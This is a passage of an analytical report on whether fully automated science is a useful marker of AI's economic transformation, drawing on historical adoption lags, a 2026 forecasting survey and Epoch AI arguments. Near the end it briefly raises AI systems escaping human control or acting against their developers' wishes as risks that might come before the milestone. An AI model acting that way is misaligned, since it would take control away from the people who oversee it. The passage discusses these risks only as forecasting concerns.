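where each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation in years. Say $\sigma_M$ is 10 years. If $\sigma_L$ is 5, the arrival of the milestone cuts the uncertainty about transformation from 11 years to 5. If $\sigma_L$ is 15, it cuts the uncertainty only from 18 years to 15, so people would know little more about the date than before.

Lags for single technologies are hard to predict, as the range of 20 to 69 years in Gross and colleagues' sample suggests. But transformation might need only one of many possible technologies. If lags are spread evenly from 0 to 40 years, the standard deviation for any one technology is almost 12 years. The quickest of ten independent technologies would arrive after 3.6 years on average, with a standard deviation of about 3 years. Real technologies aren't independent, because a shortage of electricity or a cautious regulator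 could delay all ten, so the true uncertainty is probably between these two standard deviations.

The automation of science can indicate *whether* transformation is coming if transformation is much more likely with it than without it. Historical lags hardly affect this, because even a forty-year lag delays a technology's spread without preventing it. Nor do they determine the size of the effect, since a constant lag postpones the impact of a surge of discoveries without reducing it. A critic who expects small effects needs another reason, such as physical experiments that AI can't speed up or a lack of money to develop the discoveries.

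### What forecasters expect after rapid progress

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is a survey that comes close to testing the milestone directly. It asked people to forecast the American economy assuming that AI reaches a specified level by the end of 2030. The respondents were economists, AI experts from industry and policy, members of the public, and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average.

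In the "rapid" scenario, AI researchers do years of work in months, weeks or days and create technologies such as materials that revolutionise energy storage. No human freelance software engineer can outperform AI, and AI agents run companies as well as highly competent chief executives do. Robots can do the most demanding factory work on their own, and can wash the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home in the world. A system counts only if it is about as cheap and reliable as a human professional. The scenario doesn't require AI to do all research, but in other respects, such as housework, it requires more than the science-automation milestone does.

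The scenario specifies AI's capabilities but not its adoption. According to the instructions, regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep AI from doing everything it was capable of, so forecasters had to estimate the lag between capability and adoption themselves.

| Group | Respondents | Average probability of the rapid scenario | Growth in 2045–49, all things considered | Growth in 2045–49, rapid scenario | 80% interval, rapid scenario |
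|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 14% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 52 | 16% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 13% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 401 | 18% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The growth figures are medians of yearly rates, and an extra percentage point compounds over time. The economists' forecasts imply that the American economy would be 25 percent larger in 2050 in the rapid scenario than in their all-things-considered view. But 3.5 percent growth is below the average of about 4 percent from 1951 to 1973. No group's median is close to the 30 percent a year that some writers on AI have discussed, although a quarter of the AI experts gave a central forecast of at least 10 percent.

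Economists expect AI to raise productivity more than their GDP forecasts imply, because they also expect fewer people to work. In the rapid scenario, their median forecast is that the share of adults in the labour force will fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. They expect output per hour to grow 4 percent a year in the late 2040s, twice the rate they expect if AI progress is slow.

### Late effects or small ones?

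A low forecast for the late 2040s could mean that economists expect a surge after 2050, or that they expect no surge. The forecasts for earlier years help a little to distinguish these. For 2025–29, the median economist expects growth of 2.0 percent with slow AI progress and 3.3 percent with rapid progress, a gap of 1.3 percentage points. For 2045–49, the gap is 1.5 points. If economists expected a long delay and then a boom before 2050, the gap should widen much more. The AI experts' gap widens from 1.4 points to 2.7.

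The economists' numbers therefore look more like a forecast of a modest effect than of a large, delayed one. They don't rule out a large effect after 2050, because that is only twenty years after the scenario's capabilities arrive, and electricity took about forty years from the first central power stations to raise productivity.

This survey isn't separate evidence for long lags, because the economists had in mind much the same history as this report describes. Their most common reason for expecting modest growth was slow and uneven diffusion, and they pointed to electrification, cars and personal computers. The survey shows that economists find the analogy with these technologies convincing, but the analogy still has to be judged on its merits.

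The survey also has weaknesses. Only about 3 percent of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed it, and only two of the 69 participating economists came from the group of well-known economists. The participating economists were younger and more often European than those invited. Adjusting for these differences lowered their median growth forecast in the rapid scenario from 4.0 to 3.5 percent. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards them.

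However, a shorter survey of a different panel in February 2026 gave similar results. The median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the other survey, but still forecast growth of only 4.0 percent for 2045–49 if it happened. The two groups of economists differed more on how soon such AI would arrive than on how it would affect growth.

### Why the milestone would leave so much uncertain

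Karger and colleagues also measured where the uncertainty in the growth forecasts comes from. They pooled the economists' probability distributions and divided the total variance into four parts:

| Source of variance in economists' growth forecasts | 2025–29 | 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's own uncertainty about growth, for a given level of AI | 79% | 75% |
| Disagreement about growth, for a given level of AI | 16% | 19% |
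| Each forecaster's own uncertainty about the level of AI | 5% | 5% |
| Disagreement about the level of AI | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the economic effects of AI is thus over fifty times as important as disagreement about its capabilities. This contradicts Cunningham's 2025 argument that people who disagree about AI's economic future mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve.

The last row is so small partly because of what goes into it. It equals

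$$\operatorname{Var}(p_i) \times \Delta^2$$

where $p_i$ is forecaster $i$'s probability of the rapid scenario and $\Delta$ is the average difference in growth between that scenario and the others. For 2025–29, $\Delta$ works out at about one percentage point. Two economists whose probabilities differ by 10 percentage points would then differ by only 0.1 points in their expected growth. Among people who thought rapid progress would add 20 points to growth, the same disagreement about AI would contribute 400 times as much variance. Cunningham could therefore be right about the wider debate, which includes people who expect explosive growth, even if he is wrong about these economists.

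The calculation also combines the slow scenario with the moderate one, in which AI is an effective collaborator but not a replacement. Economists disagreed a lot about which of these was more likely, and the calculation counts that as disagreement about effects. Correcting for this would probably move only one or two percent of the variance, judging by how close the growth forecasts for the two scenarios are. People may also have imagined different things when they read "rapid". Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because those who departed from the description mostly made the same assumptions: better software and slower progress in robotics.

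The best figure for judging the milestone as a marker is the spread of growth forecasts that assume rapid AI progress. The standard deviation of the economists' pooled forecast for 2045–49 is 2.2 percentage points overall and 2.7 in the rapid scenario. Learning that the AI in that scenario had arrived would raise their estimate of growth but make them less certain of it.

### Ordinary work might come first

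Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett object to focusing on science for a different reason. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that AI will change the economy mainly by doing ordinary jobs. An AI that can do office work, drive and stack shelves doesn't need to discover anything, so it could affect the economy without the delay of turning a discovery into an invention and then a product.

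American output per hour grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. By official estimates, private research and development (R&D) contributed 0.2 percentage points of this, and Erdil and Barnett estimate that public R&D contributed about as much. Together they account for only about a fifth of the growth. About half came from workers having more capital, and the rest from sources such as better management, practice and the spread of existing knowledge. Firms spend about twenty times as much on labour in general as on R&D labour, so AI companies have a much bigger market in ordinary work than in R&D.

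The one-fifth figure is probably too low, because R&D is one of the reasons firms buy more capital. A company that replaces its machines with better ones is investing in the results of research. In standard growth theory, if capital earns a third of income, a 1% gain in TFP raises output per worker by about 1.5% once firms have invested in response. R&D would then explain 0.6 of the 1.9 points, or roughly a third, which weakens the argument but doesn't overturn it.

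Their other argument is about the order in which AI will acquire skills. Erdil and Barnett looked at 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six, and for only one of the five most important. The others involve handling samples, using equipment and directing long studies. An AI with all these abilities could also do most other jobs, so they expect AI to take over many of those jobs before it fully automates research.

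This argument is persuasive about *complete* automation, but partial automation could happen in the other order. So far AI has advanced remarkably far in mathematics, where most of the work is reasoning, while fewer than a quarter of American firms report using it. An AI that did nearly all of mathematics and software research but little laboratory work would fall short of the milestone, yet it could still greatly speed up some fields.

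Erdil and Barnett accept that automating only R&D would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. Using their figures, if R&D contributes 0.4 points a year and AI made it contribute ten times as much, growth would rise by 3.6 points. The median economist in the survey expects rapid AI progress to raise TFP growth in the late 2040s by only 1.4 points compared with slow progress, even though AI automates much more than R&D in the rapid scenario. Economists must expect lags, diminishing returns or other obstacles to prevent most of the potential gain.

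If Erdil and Barnett are right, the milestone comes too late to be a good marker of economic transformation, because people would see large waves of job losses first. The historical objection is that it comes decades too early. Both could be partly true, if ordinary work is automated before the milestone and the products of automated science arrive long after it. But broad automation also takes time. It skips discovery and invention, but firms still have to adopt the systems and reorganise around them, as they did with electric motors.

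### What the milestone is still good for

Karnofsky's milestone covers technological work as well as science, so it includes some of the work done during the historical lag. AI at the milestone could do much of the work that filled the first half of the lithium-ion battery's 30-year lag, although it would still have to wait for some of the tests. The full lag therefore overstates the delay that would remain after the milestone, and AI that also helped with adoption might shorten that delay further.

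A gap between the marker and the event can also be useful. Governments need years of warning to change their tax systems, retrain workers or expand the electricity grid. For them, a sign that comes ten years before a boom is better than one that comes with it, as long as false alarms aren't too common.

The strongest defence of this marker is that some effects of scientific progress don't depend on wide diffusion. The atomic bomb changed international politics before nuclear power contributed anything to economic output. A government with far better military research than its rivals could gain power over them without any change in economic growth. The effects of AI systems escaping human control wouldn't depend on households and firms adopting them either.

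Large changes from AI could even lower growth. One economist in the survey wrote that rapid progress might lead to a loss of control, large-scale conflict or misuse of bioweapons, and that growth could fall to zero as a result. The economists' interval of 1 to 7 percent therefore combines low-growth worlds where AI changed little with ones where it did enormous damage. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some of the respondents with the highest growth forecasts also argued that American GDP might no longer be a relevant indicator in a radically changed world, where it isn't clear, for example, whether activity in space would count.

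This defence has limits. A weapon has to be built after it is designed, and the Manhattan Project needed huge industrial plants as well as physicists. The milestone could come too late to warn of some dangers, because an AI could help someone make a pathogen, or act against its developers' wishes, before it can do all scientific work. It is also unlikely to have a clear date, since AI will probably take over research one task at a time.

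### Other markers and what they miss

Four alternatives come up often, and each leaves out something important.

| Marker | What it tracks best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | Wide diffusion of cheaper or better production | Military and political effects, free products, and any warning beforehand |
| Share of work automated | Replacement of human labour | New technologies, and whether the automated work mattered much |
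| AI revenue | What customers pay for AI now | Benefits that AI companies can't charge for, and AI they use themselves |
| Physical production without human labour | Whether industry can expand without more workers | Effects that need only software, information or persuasion |

Growth is the most direct measure of an economic transformation, but it is slow to reveal a moderate one. If growth varies by $\sigma$ from year to year and rises by $\Delta$ on average, the number of years before the rise stands out from ordinary variation is roughly

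$$n = \left(\frac{2\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

With $\sigma$ at 2 percentage points, a rise in annual growth from 2.5 to 3.5 percent takes about 16 years to show clearly, while a jump to 30 percent would show in the first year. Growth can also stay low during a transformation. Britain's economy grew by only about 1 to 2 percent a year for most of the Industrial Revolution, which is the standard in the definition of transformative AI.

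The share of work automated fits Erdil and Barnett's view best, because it would rise even if AI discovered nothing. But it is hard to decide which work to count. Machines already do most of the farm work that people did in 1800, and people moved to other jobs. In 2016, Karnofsky avoided part of this problem by counting only the jobs that existed that year. Surveys usually measure something weaker, such as how many hours of work AI assists, and an economy can use AI for most of its work without being transformed. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects generative AI to assist 62 percent of working hours by 2050, up from about 3 percent in 2024, but expects growth of only 3.5 percent.

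AI revenue is a convenient measure because companies report it often and in dollars, but it reflects price as well as usefulness. If AI does work that used to cost \$1 trillion and competition cuts the price to a tenth, revenue is only \$100 billion. Revenue tracks research especially poorly because, as Epoch AI notes, most of the value of R&D goes to people other than the company that pays for it. A laboratory that kept its best system for its own research might report no revenue from it.

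Physical production without human labour would show that one of the main historical bottlenecks had gone. If capital earns a third of national income, doubling the number of machines without adding workers raises output by only about 26 percent. If the machines can also do the workers' jobs, doubling them doubles output, and some of that output can be more machines. The relevant measure would be how long a group of mines, power stations and factories takes to build a copy of itself with almost no human help. A demonstration in one factory wouldn't be enough, because its parts and electricity might still come from thousands of workers elsewhere.

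The best marker depends on which effect someone wants to anticipate. For fast economic growth, the full automation of science is most informative alongside evidence that robots can build and run an industrial supply chain, because much of the historical delay would remain if only design were automated. For weapons or loss of control, the other markers would probably change too late to give useful warning, and even waiting until science is fully automated to start worrying may be too late.
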